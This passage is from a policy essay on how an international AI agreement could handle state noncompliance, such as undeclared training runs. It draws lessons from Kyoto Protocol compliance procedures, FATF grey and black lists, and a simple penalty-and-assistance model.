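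Kokkvoll Tveit uses Norway, which missed its Gothenburg target for nitrogen oxides, to explain the negative effect. Expert groups had warned the government early and repeatedly. A 1999 study estimated that compliance would cost 200–300 million Norwegian kroner a year, which Norway could easily afford. Yet its policies on these emissions stayed weak until 2007. Meanwhile, skilled officials in other ministries helped the oil industry find and extract more oil and gas, which increased emissions. Norway's capacity helped it pursue its leaders' top priorities, which did not include compliance.

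The same could happen with AI. A government with many chip engineers could be good at both inspecting data centers and hiding a training run. But Norway's case doesn't fully support the enforcement school either. Norway began taxing nitrogen oxides in 2007, too late to meet the deadline, and cut emissions further than it otherwise would have, although no international body was threatening to punish it.

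These results don't show that Hostland could do without help. Most of the 31 states have middling or high capacity by world standards, even though Ukraine's income per person under the earliest protocol was less than a tenth of Luxembourg's. Governments that can already measure their emissions and write a tax law may gain little from more capacity. The regressions also don't include a measure of whether a state intended to comply, so they average over willing and unwilling governments. If capacity helps willing states comply and helps unwilling ones pursue something else, the average effect could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on the mix of states in the sample. That would help explain why the human-rights and air-pollution results differ.

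### A small model of effort

A simple model shows why the same response can work on one state and fail on another. Suppose a state can try to prevent a violation, such as an undeclared training run on its territory. Trying costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If the violation happens, the state gains *b* and expects a penalty *P*, whether or not it tried to prevent the violation. All four values are illustrative, and *b*, *c* and *P* are in the same arbitrary units.

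Without effort the violation happens, and the state ends up with *b* − *P*. With effort it still happens with probability 1 − *q*, and the state pays *c* in any case, so it expects (1 − *q*)(*b* − *P*) − *c*. Subtracting one result from the other shows that effort is worthwhile only if

*q*(*P* − *b*) > *c*.

Assistance mainly raises *q*, and pressure raises *P*. For Hostland, we assume *q* = 0.1, because its three officials rarely catch anything, and *b* = 0, because the government gains nothing from its customer's model. Northland controls its own facility, so *q* = 0.95, and it values the model at *b* = 200. Effort costs each of them 8.

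| Case | *q* | *b* | *P* | *q*(*P* − *b*) | Makes the effort? | Violations prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostland at the start | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 5 | No | None |
| Hostland under more pressure | 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 10 | Yes | 10% |
| Hostland with assistance | 0.8 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Yes | 80% |
| Northland at the start | 0.95 | 200 | 50 | −142.5 | No | None |
| Northland with assistance | 1 | 200 | 50 | −150 | No | None |
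| Northland under more pressure | 0.95 | 200 | 210 | 9.5 | Yes | 95% |

Doubling the penalty gets Hostland's officials to try, but they still miss nine runs out of ten. Hostland expects to lose 98 units when it tries (a 90% chance of losing 100, plus the 8 it spends) and 100 when it doesn't, so it suffers almost the whole penalty for runs it had no means of stopping. With assistance and the old penalty, it misses two runs out of ten and expects to lose 18 units.

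Assistance wouldn't change Northland's behavior. Northland would have no reason to use even perfect control over its own facility, and covering the whole cost of the effort wouldn't give it one. To change its behavior, the penalty has to exceed *b* + *c*/*q*, or about 208. This fits the rule of Downs and colleagues that a penalty must at least match the gain from cheating.

*P* is an expected penalty, so it depends on the chance of getting caught. If the compliance body has only a one-in-four chance of finding the site, the penalty after discovery would have to exceed about 834. Better detection therefore puts pressure on Northland. It would also expose more of Hostland's failures without making Hostland any better able to prevent them.

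Hostland also needs some motive. If *P* were zero, it wouldn't spend 8 units on effort even after assistance had raised *q* to 0.8, because it would gain nothing. At that point, a penalty just above 10 would be enough, as would a belief among its leaders that an undeclared run might harm their own country, which makes *b* negative. The management school would add that most governments feel some obligation to keep their word. The discomfort of breaking it can be counted as part of *P*, though Chayes and Chayes would probably object to treating a sense of duty as a penalty.

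### Combining the two

Many states would need both assistance and pressure. Suppose again that Hostland's president owns shares in one of the data centers, so that the leadership gains 60 from the customer's business. At the start *q* is 0.1 and *P* is 50. Raising only *q*, to 0.8, changes nothing, because the expected penalty is still smaller than the gain. Raising only *P*, to 100, also fails, because 0.1 × (100 − 60) is 4, less than the cost of 8. But if the compliance body does both, 0.8 × 40 is 32, which exceeds the cost. The president then allows the inspections, and they stop four-fifths of the violations.

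The political scientist Jonas Tallberg's *Paths to Compliance* (2002) argues that management and enforcement are most effective together, based on how the European Union deals with members that fail to apply its law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first discusses the problem with the government. It can then send formal warnings and finally take the government to the EU's court, which can fine a state that ignores its judgment. Tallberg described this as a ladder. A government that has a slow ministry or has misunderstood a rule can fix the problem on the lower rungs, while the prospect of court gives a reluctant government a reason to settle early.

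An AI compliance body would probably have a shorter ladder. EU members have accepted a court whose jurisdiction they can't refuse case by case, but few governments seem ready to accept one for AI. Each rung also takes time, and the training run in Hostland lasted only 120 days, so the body might have to offer help and prepare penalties at the same time, at least while a run was still under way.

Oil tankers are a good example of the combination outside the EU. From 1954 a treaty limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Discharges were hard to measure and ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments switched to requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil from mixing with the water that ships take on for stability. Compliance was close to perfect. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a rule that shipping authorities could check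 easily. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Both explanations seem right, since an inspector who finds a missing tank needs some power to act on it. The drafters of an AI agreement might likewise prefer rules about equipment, such as a requirement to register chips, over rules about what customers calculate. They might also let suppliers refuse chips to unregistered sites.

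Several environmental treaties already have noncompliance procedures that aim to help members comply but may lead to harsher measures, such as suspending a member's rights, as *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024) explains. This mix of help and pressure can be hard to agree on. *State to state procedures before environmental compliance committees still alive* describes a long conflict between governments that wanted states to be able to bring cases against one another and those that preferred advice, money and technology. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably have the same argument, with states likely to receive aid on one side and states that fear a hidden training run on the other.

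### Whether pressure can build capacity

A critic could object that *q* is fixed in the model unless someone else pays to raise it, when Hostland could hire its own inspectors. Perhaps Hostland has only three officials because failure has never had consequences for it, and a large enough penalty would make its finance ministry fund more.

The model supports this objection up to a point. Suppose Hostland can raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.8 by itself if it spends 50 units a year on a better inspectorate. With a penalty of 50, the inspectorate would reduce Hostland's expected losses from 50 to 18, saving 32, which is less than it costs. With a penalty of 100, losses would fall from 98 to 28, saving 70, so Hostland should build it. Pressure has then produced capacity without any aid, and other members have avoided the risk of rewarding failure.

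But Hostland has to possess the 50 units and find people who can read a log of chip use, and a penalty provides neither. Hiring and legislation might take two years, and during that time the government would keep being penalized for runs it couldn't stop. The tanker owners could respond to the threat of detention because they could buy the tanks, and Norway could have responded too. Pressure is most likely to build capacity in states that have money and skilled people but use them for other things, which is a form of deliberate laxity.

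For a state that really lacks the means to comply, the compliance body could attach the penalty to steps the state can take, rather than to the run itself. Suppose Hostland faces no penalty for a customer's undeclared run, but loses 10 units if it refuses to introduce a customer-identification bill and let foreign trainers into the data centers. It loses only 8 by trying, so it tries. Under the original rule, the penalty had to exceed 80 to make Hostland try. The trainers can then raise *q*, which no penalty could do quickly.

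The same arrangement would hardly affect Northland. It would welcome the trainers, show them around its declared data centers and continue the run at the military site, so its penalty has to be tied to the run.

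## Sorting by the obligation broken: the Kyoto Protocol's two branches

A compliance body could avoid judging whether each state was unable or unwilling to comply if the agreement settled in advance which duties lead to assistance and which to pressure. Governments tried this under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. Its Compliance Committee has a facilitative branch, which helps states, and an enforcement branch, which can penalise them. The obligation and the class of state determine which branch takes a case.

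### How a case reaches a branch

Governments adopted the Committee's rules, Decision 27/CMP.1, in December 2005. A case usually starts with a technical review, under guidelines that the UN climate secretariat, UNFCCC, published together with the rules. Each industrialised member reports its emissions every year, and a team of experts checks the report. The experts can't be nationals of the country under review, and its government can't nominate or pay them.

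If the team sees a problem, it asks the government about it, advises on how to fix it and allows time to do so. The team's final report lists a problem as a "question of implementation", the formal name for a suspected breach, only if it concerns a mandatory requirement and remains unresolved. The team must refrain from "any political judgement", so it can write that an inventory is incomplete but not that a government is hiding something.

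A state can also raise a question about itself, or about another state if it has supporting information. When a state reports itself, the Committee doesn't examine whether the question is well founded. This would suit Hostland, whose officials could ask for help before anyone accused them.

The chairs and vice-chairs of the two branches then allocate the case by checking which branch's list of duties includes the obligation. The enforcement branch handles three kinds of breach: exceeding an emissions limit, breaking the main rules for measuring and reporting emissions, and failing the conditions for taking part in emissions trading. It can hear these cases only against countries in Annex I of the climate convention, a list of industrialised states that includes the former communist countries of Europe. Developing countries had no emissions limits under the protocol and can't come before the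 enforcement branch.

Annex I membership is a very rough substitute for a finding that a state is able to comply, because the list groups Ukraine with Switzerland. However, the Committee must respect any flexibility that governments have granted to the former communist states.

The branch responsible for a missed limit also depends on timing. During the commitment period, the facilitative branch can warn a state that it is likely to miss its limit and advise it on what to do. Once the period is over and the experts have checked the final figures, the enforcement branch handles the shortfall.

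### What each branch can do

The facilitative branch can give advice, make recommendations, and help a state find money, technology and training. The enforcement branch has less choice. If a state has broken the measurement or reporting rules, the branch declares it noncompliant and requires a plan within three months. The plan must analyse the causes of the breach and set a timetable of no more than a year for fixing it. The branch takes into account the "cause, type, degree and frequency" of the breach when it applies these consequences. Cause therefore has some influence after the finding of noncompliance, though the state itself writes the analysis.

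If the breach also means that a state fails a condition for emissions trading, the branch must suspend that state's trading rights, however good its excuse. Besides punishing the state, suspension protects buyers, who can't rely on a tonne of emissions from a country that doesn't know how much it emits.

The heaviest consequences apply to a state that exceeds its limit. For every tonne of excess, the branch deducts 1.3 tonnes from the state's allowance for the next period. It also requires a plan from the state and stops it from selling allowances. Suppose a country may emit 500 million tonnes, including any allowances it has bought, and emits 550 million. It loses 65 million tonnes from its next allowance, which is the 50 million excess plus a 30% penalty of 15 million.

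A government that could have complied might find such a loan attractive. Buying 50 million tonnes now costs more than buying 65 million later if the price falls by over 23%. The government also helps to negotiate its next allowance, so it can ask for a larger one to absorb the deduction. A country that has exceeded its limit rarely has anything to sell, so it loses little when it is barred from selling. It would be hard for a penalty like this to satisfy Downs and colleagues' rule that a penalty has to match the gain from cheating.

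### Greece and its inventory

Greece was the first state to go through the enforcement branch. UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee to the Conference of the Parties* (2008) reproduces the decisions. In the first half of 2007, the technical work on Greece's emissions inventory moved from a contractor to the environment ministry, and by early 2008 part of it had moved to another contractor. The expert review took place during the first move. The experts couldn't establish who was responsible for what or whether the old team had passed on its knowledge, and they couldn't meet the new staff. Greece had also submitted its inventory for 2005 more than seven months late, on 23 November 2007.

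Because the problem affected trading rights, the branch used its faster procedure.

| Step | Ordinary procedure | Faster procedure | Greece, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary examination | 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 22 January |
| State's written reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 26 February |
| Hearing, if the state asks for one | Within 4 weeks | Within 2 weeks | 4–5 March |
| Preliminary finding | Within 4 weeks of the hearing | Within 6 weeks of notice or 2 weeks of the hearing, whichever is shorter | 6 March |
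| State's second reply | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 April |
| Final decision | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 17 April |

At the hearing, Greece reported that it had clarified responsibilities and improved its staffing. The branch acknowledged the progress but didn't have enough information to conclude that the problem was over. It wanted experts to visit the country and review an inventory that the new system had produced. Until then, Greece bore the burden of showing that its system worked. The branch confirmed the suspension in April, with one member voting against. By then Greece had submitted its next inventory on time, but the branch decided that this alone didn't prove the system met the guidelines.

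Nobody accused Greece of wanting to hide its emissions, and the decisions contain no finding about its ministers' intentions. The facts look like incapacity, since Greece lost staff and knowledge when it changed contractors. It was nevertheless publicly declared noncompliant and lost its trading rights, even though the facilitative branch had a mandate to arrange training. The enforcement branch could have referred the question to the facilitative branch at any time. The rules don't give the facilitative branch a matching power to refer a stubborn state to the enforcement branch.

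The suspension lasted about seven months. In October the branch rejected Greece's repair plan as inadequate and asked for a new one. According to UNFCCC, Greece applied on 27 October to have its rights restored. The branch took up the request in UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008), dated 13 November, and Greece regained its rights.

This is only moderate support for the argument that pressure can build capacity in a state that has money and skilled people. Greece had begun to reorganise its system before the case started, so the suspension may just have sped up the work. A country with no statisticians to hire would have stayed suspended for longer.

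### Which states the branch reached

Canada's case began on 14 April 2008. Expert reviewers had found that its registry, the electronic system for holding and transferring emissions allowances, didn't meet the rules at the time they published their review. The enforcement branch held a hearing on 14 June and dropped the case the next day. The case concerned only the registry. Canada's emissions were already far above its target, but the branch had no power to consider them until the commitment period ended.

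Six more states later came before the branch, and their cases had more in common with Greece's.

| State | Former communist country? | Main subject of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | No | National inventory system |
| Canada | No | Registry |
| Croatia | Yes | Size of its emissions allowance |
| Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania, Slovakia | Yes | National inventory system |

Most of these governments had smaller and poorer administrations than Germany or Japan. The states that break an obligation to run a good statistical system are mainly those that struggle to run one, and the protocol assigned that obligation to the branch with penalties. There was a reasonable case for this, since every other rule depended on the figures. But as a result, the enforcement branch spent most of its time on states more like Hostland than Northland.

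Luxembourg shows the opposite error. By October 2008 it was almost three years late with a national report on its climate policies, though it was one of the richest countries in the world and had little excuse. The full Committee noted this "with increasing concern" and did nothing more. Luxembourg was treated differently from Greece because annual inventories come under Article 7, paragraph 1, of the protocol, which is on the enforcement branch's list, while periodic national reports come under paragraph 2, which isn't. A compliance body that considered whether each country was able and willing to comply would probably have been gentler with Greece and firmer with Luxembourg.

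The facilitative branch might have filled this gap, but its one early test went badly. In 2006 South Africa, acting for the developing countries' negotiating group, complained that a number of industrialised states were late with reports on their progress. The branch could offer nothing harsher than advice, but its members still couldn't agree on whether to offer it. They reached neither consensus nor the three-quarters majority that the rules require when consensus fails. Cooperative procedures can become political too, at least when one group of states brings the complaint against another.

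### Speed and fairness

The enforcement branch was fast for an international body. It suspended Greece 108 days after receiving the question about it, and dropped the case against Canada after 62 days. But the branch acts only after a review, for which the rules allow a year. Canada's review took almost 13 months from the day Canada submitted its report, so the branch reached its decision about 15 months after the submission, long after a 120-day AI training run would have ended.

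A procedure that does not examine motive also depends heavily on consistent technical reviews. If one team is stricter than another, two states with the same weakness get different treatment. The branch saw this risk in the Greek case and asked its experts whether other teams applied the same methods. The Committee later warned that a shortage of experts and money could seriously compromise the reviews. The Committee's own budget was only about $1 million for 2008 and 2009, and it had collected little more than half of the additional voluntary contributions it hoped for.

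Still, the procedure avoided an argument about good faith. Greece could discuss contractors and staff without having to defend its motives, and the branch could reach a decision without intelligence reports or cabinet minutes. This is an advantage for duties that experts can check from documents.

### Leaving before the penalty

In December 2011 Canada announced that it would withdraw from the protocol. The withdrawal took effect a year later, just before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch could judge a state's emissions only after experts had reviewed the figures for 2012, and the rules then gave every state another 100 days to buy allowances. Canada had left well before then, so it never faced the 1.3 deduction.

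Like Northland, Canada had capable statisticians, a working government and enough money to buy allowances. But it acted openly and used its right under the treaty to withdraw. Leaving wasn't a breach, so Canada wasn't strictly a deliberate defector. For the other members, the result was much the same as defection, because the state with the most to lose from enforcement could avoid it by leaving.

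Threatening to expel such a state would be pointless. Yang (2006) points out in *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* that expulsion from an environmental treaty frees a state from the treaty's burdens and makes the original breach worse. The threat of expulsion can deter World Trade Organization members because they would lose valuable trade privileges. Yang adds that when an institution depends on one or a few states, those states can sanction it by threatening to leave. This problem would be severe for an AI agreement because it would depend heavily on the United States and China.

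One remedy is to give members a benefit they would miss, such as the right to buy advanced chips from other members. This would have more effect on a state that imports its chips than on one that makes them. Drafters could also make penalties take effect during a training run or soon after it, rather than several years later. Neither measure would stop a government that already had the chips and valued the model highly enough. Northland, for example, could give notice of withdrawal and keep running its facility.

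### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement dropped the enforcement branch. Article 15 requires its compliance committee to be facilitative, "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The committee can open a case on its own initiative when a state hasn't submitted a required climate plan or report. It can then talk to the government, help it look for finance or recommend an action plan, but it can't suspend rights or deduct from an allowance. Each country sets its own target, and missing it is not in itself a breach. The committee has less need to tell unable states from unwilling ones, since it can only offer help to either.

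The Paris Agreement's compliance system is mild, yet the United States has withdrawn from the agreement twice. Governments may leave because they dislike the commitments, whatever the penalty for breaking them. Canada's exit from the Kyoto Protocol is therefore weak evidence that tough enforcement drives states away.

Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties*, expect Washington to support enforcement when it would change other countries' behaviour a lot and American behaviour only a little. They think the same logic probably applies to other states. If it does, deciding which duties go to which branch would be one of the hardest parts of an AI treaty to negotiate, because each government could see from the list which penalties it was likely to face.

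### AI obligations that could be sorted this way

Sorting by obligation would work best for duties that a government carries out itself. Violations of a ban on undeclared runs in government facilities, or of a duty to declare every state-owned data center, could go straight to an enforcement branch. A short period for correction, like the one Kyoto's expert teams give, would allow for cases where an agency had acted without its leaders' knowledge. The hard part would be detecting violations, because a government would leave a hidden site out of its annual report.

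A duty to pass a customer-identification law, keep a register of chips or staff an inspectorate is closer to Kyoto's duty to run an inventory system. Such duties could start in a facilitative branch and move to enforcement after a fixed date, perhaps three years after a state joins. Hostland would get help first, and a government that was stalling would know when the help would run out. The date would have to depend on when assistance arrived, or Hostland could face penalties because its donors were slow.

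An AI agreement could also adapt Kyoto's trading conditions into a rule that applies whatever a state's motive. A state without a working register could lose the right to import more AI chips until experts confirmed that the register worked. This would partly protect Hostland, by keeping the number of chips from growing faster than its ability to monitor them. But Hostland would also lose investment, so the rule would need to come with training and a quick way to regain the right to import.

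Sorting by the obligation broken doesn't work for the duty to prevent undeclared runs by private customers. Hostland would break the same obligation as a government that tells its officials to ignore a favoured company, so both cases would go to the same branch.

Drafters could try to separate the two cases by sending breaches in state facilities to enforcement and breaches in private ones to facilitation. Northland would then have a reason to sell its military site to a friendly company before the run began, so that its breach went to facilitation. Dividing states into classes, as Annex I did, would put Northland back under enforcement if the classes were based on computing capacity. But a small state with a complicit president would still go to the facilitative branch, which would send trainers the president did not intend to let into the data center.

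## Sorting by political commitment: the grey and black lists against money laundering

Sorting states by the obligation they broke doesn't work for the duty to control private actors, because Hostland and a complicit government would both break it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has dealt with that kind of duty since 1989. It sets standards against money laundering (hiding the criminal origin of money), terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. These standards require governments to supervise banks and company registries and to prosecute people who abuse them.

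FATF tells a government what is missing, asks its leaders to commit to fixing it, and sorts countries mainly by whether they make and keep that commitment, so it doesn't have to establish why a government fell short. FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone. According to FATF (2025), its 40 members decide every listing and delisting by consensus, and nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries.

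### From evaluation to delisting

The process starts with a *mutual evaluation*, in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws and their results. They give two sets of scores (FATF, 2021). *Technical compliance* measures whether the necessary laws and institutions exist, and covers 40 recommendations. *Effectiveness* measures whether the system works, and covers 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators catch money launderers.

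If a similar body evaluated Hostland, a new customer-identification law would immediately raise its score for laws. Its score for results would stay low until an official could name the customer behind a large account. Comparing the two scores helps show which part of ability is missing, but not why. Good laws with poor results could mean that investigators are untrained, or that a minister tells trained investigators to stop.

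Under the October 2024 edition of FATF's procedures, a country qualifies for review if it gets one of the two lowest grades on at least 15 of the 40 recommendations, or on three of a core group of six that includes criminalising terrorist financing and checking the identity of bank customers. It also qualifies if its effectiveness is low on six of the 11 outcomes, or low or moderate on nine with at least two low. FATF also reviews a country that won't let its evaluation be published or that stays out of the regional bodies, which FATF thinks may show a lack of political commitment.

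The country then has an *observation period*, usually 12 months, to work through a list of key actions with its evaluators' help. If it fully or largely completes all of them, the review ends without a listing. Otherwise a regional group of officials, in consultation with the government, writes an action plan with a deadline for each item. FATF asks for a "high-level political commitment" to the plan. Once the members adopt the plan, the country goes on the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list.

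When the country has finished its plan, at least five reviewers visit it, normally for two days. They meet a minister, officials and private firms, and check that the reforms work and are likely to last. Côte d'Ivoire completed these steps at a fairly typical pace. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) dates its listing to 25 October 2024. FATF judged the plan substantially complete on 19 June 2026, sent a team, and delisted the country on 30 October.

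### What a government does after it is told

The black list, officially "High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action", is for governments that won't commit to a plan or don't carry it out.

| Government's conduct after notice | FATF's response | What FATF asks of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fully or largely completes every key action during the observation period | Ends the review | Nothing |
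| Commits to an action plan | Grey list | Consider FATF's findings when assessing risk |
| Refuses to commit, or makes too little progress | Black list | Make extra checks on customers and payments |
| Still refuses, or still hasn't completed the plan | Black list with countermeasures | Limit or end some kinds of business |

FATF first judges overall progress about a year after the commitment. It may find progress insufficient if the government has missed the deadlines for most actions or stopped cooperating, or if there are other signs that the commitment "no longer applies". A compliance body could apply a similar test fairly easily, because it would have a dated promise, a list of tasks and a record of which ones the government had done.

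After its October 2026 plenary (the meeting of all members), FATF had three countries on its black list. It calls on banks to take countermeasures against North Korea and Iran and to make extra checks on Myanmar. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen.

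Vietnam's case may soon show how FATF decides between the grey and black lists. FATF said in October that it was significantly concerned about the country's pace. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that Vietnam has until February 2027 to make tangible improvements before FATF considers its next steps.

The sorting works reasonably well for a government that hadn't known or cared about the rule. Once it has a list of tasks and an offer of help, ignorance no longer explains inaction. The sorting works less well for a government that wants to act and can't. Slow progress is grounds for the black list whatever the cause, so FATF has had to make exceptions case by case. A June 2026 notice from the Securities Commission of The Bahamas said that FATF had deferred reporting for Haiti and Syria. Syria and Yemen had substantially finished their original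 plans by 2014, but they stayed on the grey list for more than a decade because war kept the inspectors out.

Myanmar is harder to classify. The army seized power in 2021 and has been fighting a civil war since, and it doesn't control parts of the border where criminals run large online scams. FATF moved the country to the black list in October 2022 because most of its plan was unfinished after the deadlines had passed. The generals surely couldn't have done some of the unfinished work, but they also had other priorities, and the procedure didn't require FATF to determine how much each contributed to the failure.

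The opposite error would matter more under an AI agreement. Northland could commit to a plan, enact the customer-identification law within months, hire inspectors and pass the on-site visit while its own run continued at the military site. It would probably finish well before Hostland, because progress on a plan depends on ability as well as will. FATF's test suits the duty to build controls on private actors, but it reveals little about a government's own hidden conduct, or about a government that promises reforms to gain time.

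### Pakistan, South Africa and Iran

FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018 with a 27-item plan, mostly about terrorist financing. By October 2019, after the last deadline had passed, Pakistan had largely completed only five items. FATF warned that it would take action, which could include telling banks to give special attention to business with Pakistan. Four months later the count was 14, and by June 2021 it was 26.

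The last item required Pakistan to show that it was investigating and prosecuting senior leaders of terrorist groups under UN sanctions. The state had police and courts that could investigate and try these men. In February 2020, days before a FATF plenary, a court convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of Lashkar-e-Taiba, the group blamed for the Mumbai attacks of 2008. In 2022 another court jailed Sajid Mir, an alleged planner of those attacks, who Pakistani officials had earlier said was dead. FATF had meanwhile added a second plan of seven items on money laundering. Pakistan completed all 34 items across the two plans, and FATF delisted it in October 2022.

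This looks more like unwillingness than incapacity, at least for the prosecutions. A country short of staff would have struggled most with the technical items, but Pakistan left the politically painful one until last, and its progress sped up after a threat. However, some of the jump from five to 14 items may have come from work already under way. A civilian government that feared these groups or their allies in the army may also have had less choice than the court system suggests.

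FATF put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023 with 22 items to address. Parliament had passed two large amending laws two months earlier, too late for FATF to see results. By February 2025 the government had dealt with 20 of them. The remaining two required a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing, which take trained investigators and years of work. *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, 2025) records that FATF removed South Africa from the list in October 2025, along with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria.

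Those last two items indicate incapacity, but earlier South African leaders had helped to create it. The country once had stronger investigators. Its evaluation described a long period of "state capture", in which people close to the government under President Jacob Zuma weakened the agencies that might have pursued them. The leaders who signed the plan in 2023 inherited those weakened agencies. FATF handled this sensibly by assessing what the present government did, which didn't require settling who was to blame.

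Iran's case shows that a political commitment does not ensure compliance. In June 2016 its government made a high-level commitment and asked for technical assistance, and FATF suspended its countermeasures (FATF 2022). When the deadlines expired in January 2018, most of the plan was still undone. In February 2020 FATF restored the countermeasures in full and listed six groups of missing items. One item was control of unlicensed money-transfer businesses, which any government would find difficult. Another required no inspectors, only the removal of an exemption in Iran's terrorist-financing law for groups it regards as fighting foreign occupation, colonialism or racism.

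Iran's parliament voted in 2018 to join the two conventions FATF wanted it to ratify, one against organised crime and one against terrorist financing, but bodies above parliament held the bills back for years. In January 2026 Iran reported on its ratification of both. FATF rejected its reservations as overly broad, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish regulator FIN-FSA. Iran reported again in September, and FATF credited it with a framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. FIN-FSA notes that most of the plan remained unaddressed ten years after the promise.

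The tasks a government leaves undone seem at least as informative as the number it completes. If the unfinished tasks all need specialists, that suggests incapacity, but if they need only a signature or an unwelcome arrest, it suggests a choice. An AI compliance body could therefore include in its action plans a few early steps that need almost no staff or money. For example, a plan could ask Hostland to write to its two data centers on the day it receives the plan, ordering them to preserve their customer records. If Hostland didn't send the letter, it would have trouble blaming a shortage of staff.

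### What listing costs a country

FATF doesn't ask banks to treat grey-listed countries as high-risk, and it discourages them from cutting off whole classes of customers. But according to FATF's *high risk and other monitored jurisdictions*, public warnings put pressure on governments that want to keep their place in the world economy. Banks have their own reasons to react to a listing, because their regulators can fine them for handling dirty money. The Basel Institute on Governance (2025) also notes that the European Union and the United Kingdom use both lists for their own purposes.

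The best-known estimate of the cost comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021). It covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and uses machine learning to choose which variables to control for. Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of gross domestic product (GDP). Separate estimates, which don't add up to that total, put the fall at about 3% of GDP for foreign direct investment, 2.9% for portfolio investment and 3.6% for other inflows, such as bank loans. If Hostland's economy were worth $10 billion, the average effect would be $760 million in lost inflows, many times the salaries of a dozen inspectors.

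That is a very large effect, and some caution is reasonable. FATF lists countries because they are badly regulated, and investors may be leaving such countries for reasons other than the listing. Control variables can account only for the reasons that researchers have measured. The average also covers countries with very different ties to foreign banks, and few of them resemble a rich financial center such as Monaco.

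A smaller flow of capital is only useful pressure if governments respond to it. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared listed and unlisted countries after FATF began its current lists in 2010. She found that listing made governments more likely to criminalise terrorist financing as FATF requires. In her account, international banks moved resources away from listed countries, which raised the cost of leaving the law unchanged. She measured whether governments adopted the law, which counts toward technical compliance. A government can pass such a law in a few months and never use it, so her result is much weaker evidence about effectiveness.

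FATF prefers to cite its totals. By October 2024, it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions and publicly identified 112, of which 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. About three-quarters of the identified jurisdictions therefore completed the process, which is a good rate, but nobody knows how many would have reformed without being listed, and FATF itself decides when a reform is sufficient.

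### Poor countries and powerful ones

The grey list is meant for governments that cooperate with FATF, yet a listed government suffers for being on it even while it does everything FATF asks. Critics object that this punishes poor states for incapacity. In support of that objection, FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said at the October 2026 plenary that evaluators had rated effectiveness as low for 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the world's least developed countries (The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*). On scores alone, almost all of those countries would qualify for review. Six of the 18 countries on the grey list at that plenary (Angola, Haiti, Laos, Nepal, South Sudan and Yemen) were among those the UN classifies as least developed.

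FATF changed its criteria in October 2024 to deal with this. A country that qualifies for review now gets priority only if it is a FATF member, is a high-income country with more than two banks, or has over $10 billion in *broad money*, roughly its cash and bank deposits. The earlier threshold for the size of the financial sector was $5 billion. FATF (2024) says that least developed countries will not get priority unless FATF agrees that they pose a significant risk, and that those it reviews may have two years of observation instead of one. It expects the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries listed in the current round of evaluations. In October 2026 the members also agreed to tailor assessments for such countries. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) describes this as a way to put high-impact reforms first.

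FATF's detailed procedures from 2024 are a little less lenient than the announcement. They spare a least developed country with more than $10 billion in broad money if the review group reaches consensus that it does not pose a significant risk, whereas the announcement required members to agree that it did pose one before reviewing it. Since one objection can prevent consensus, a single member could apparently keep such a country under review.

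The other complaint is that powerful states escape listing. The Basel Institute on Governance warns that some countries never grey-listed may still present significant risks. FATF's 2016 evaluation of the United States gave it the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies, but it scored well enough in other areas to stay clear of the thresholds. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. FATF adopted another evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and will publish it in December. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but has not put the country on either list, despite repeated requests from Kyiv.

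FATF can reply that members and rich countries now get priority whatever the size of their financial sector, and that it has listed some important ones. Turkey, a member and a G20 economy, was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024, and the United Arab Emirates was on it from 2022 to 2024. The voting rules also make it harder than it may seem for one country to veto a decision alone. If the regional group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus. But if the regional group is divided and the dispute isn't resolved at a higher level, the status quo continues. Any public warning that a country is high-risk also needs the plenary's consensus. FATF therefore has a better answer to the complaint about poor countries than to the one about powerful ones, because the new criteria determine whom it examines first, and a state with allies among the decision-makers can still influence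 what happens afterwards.

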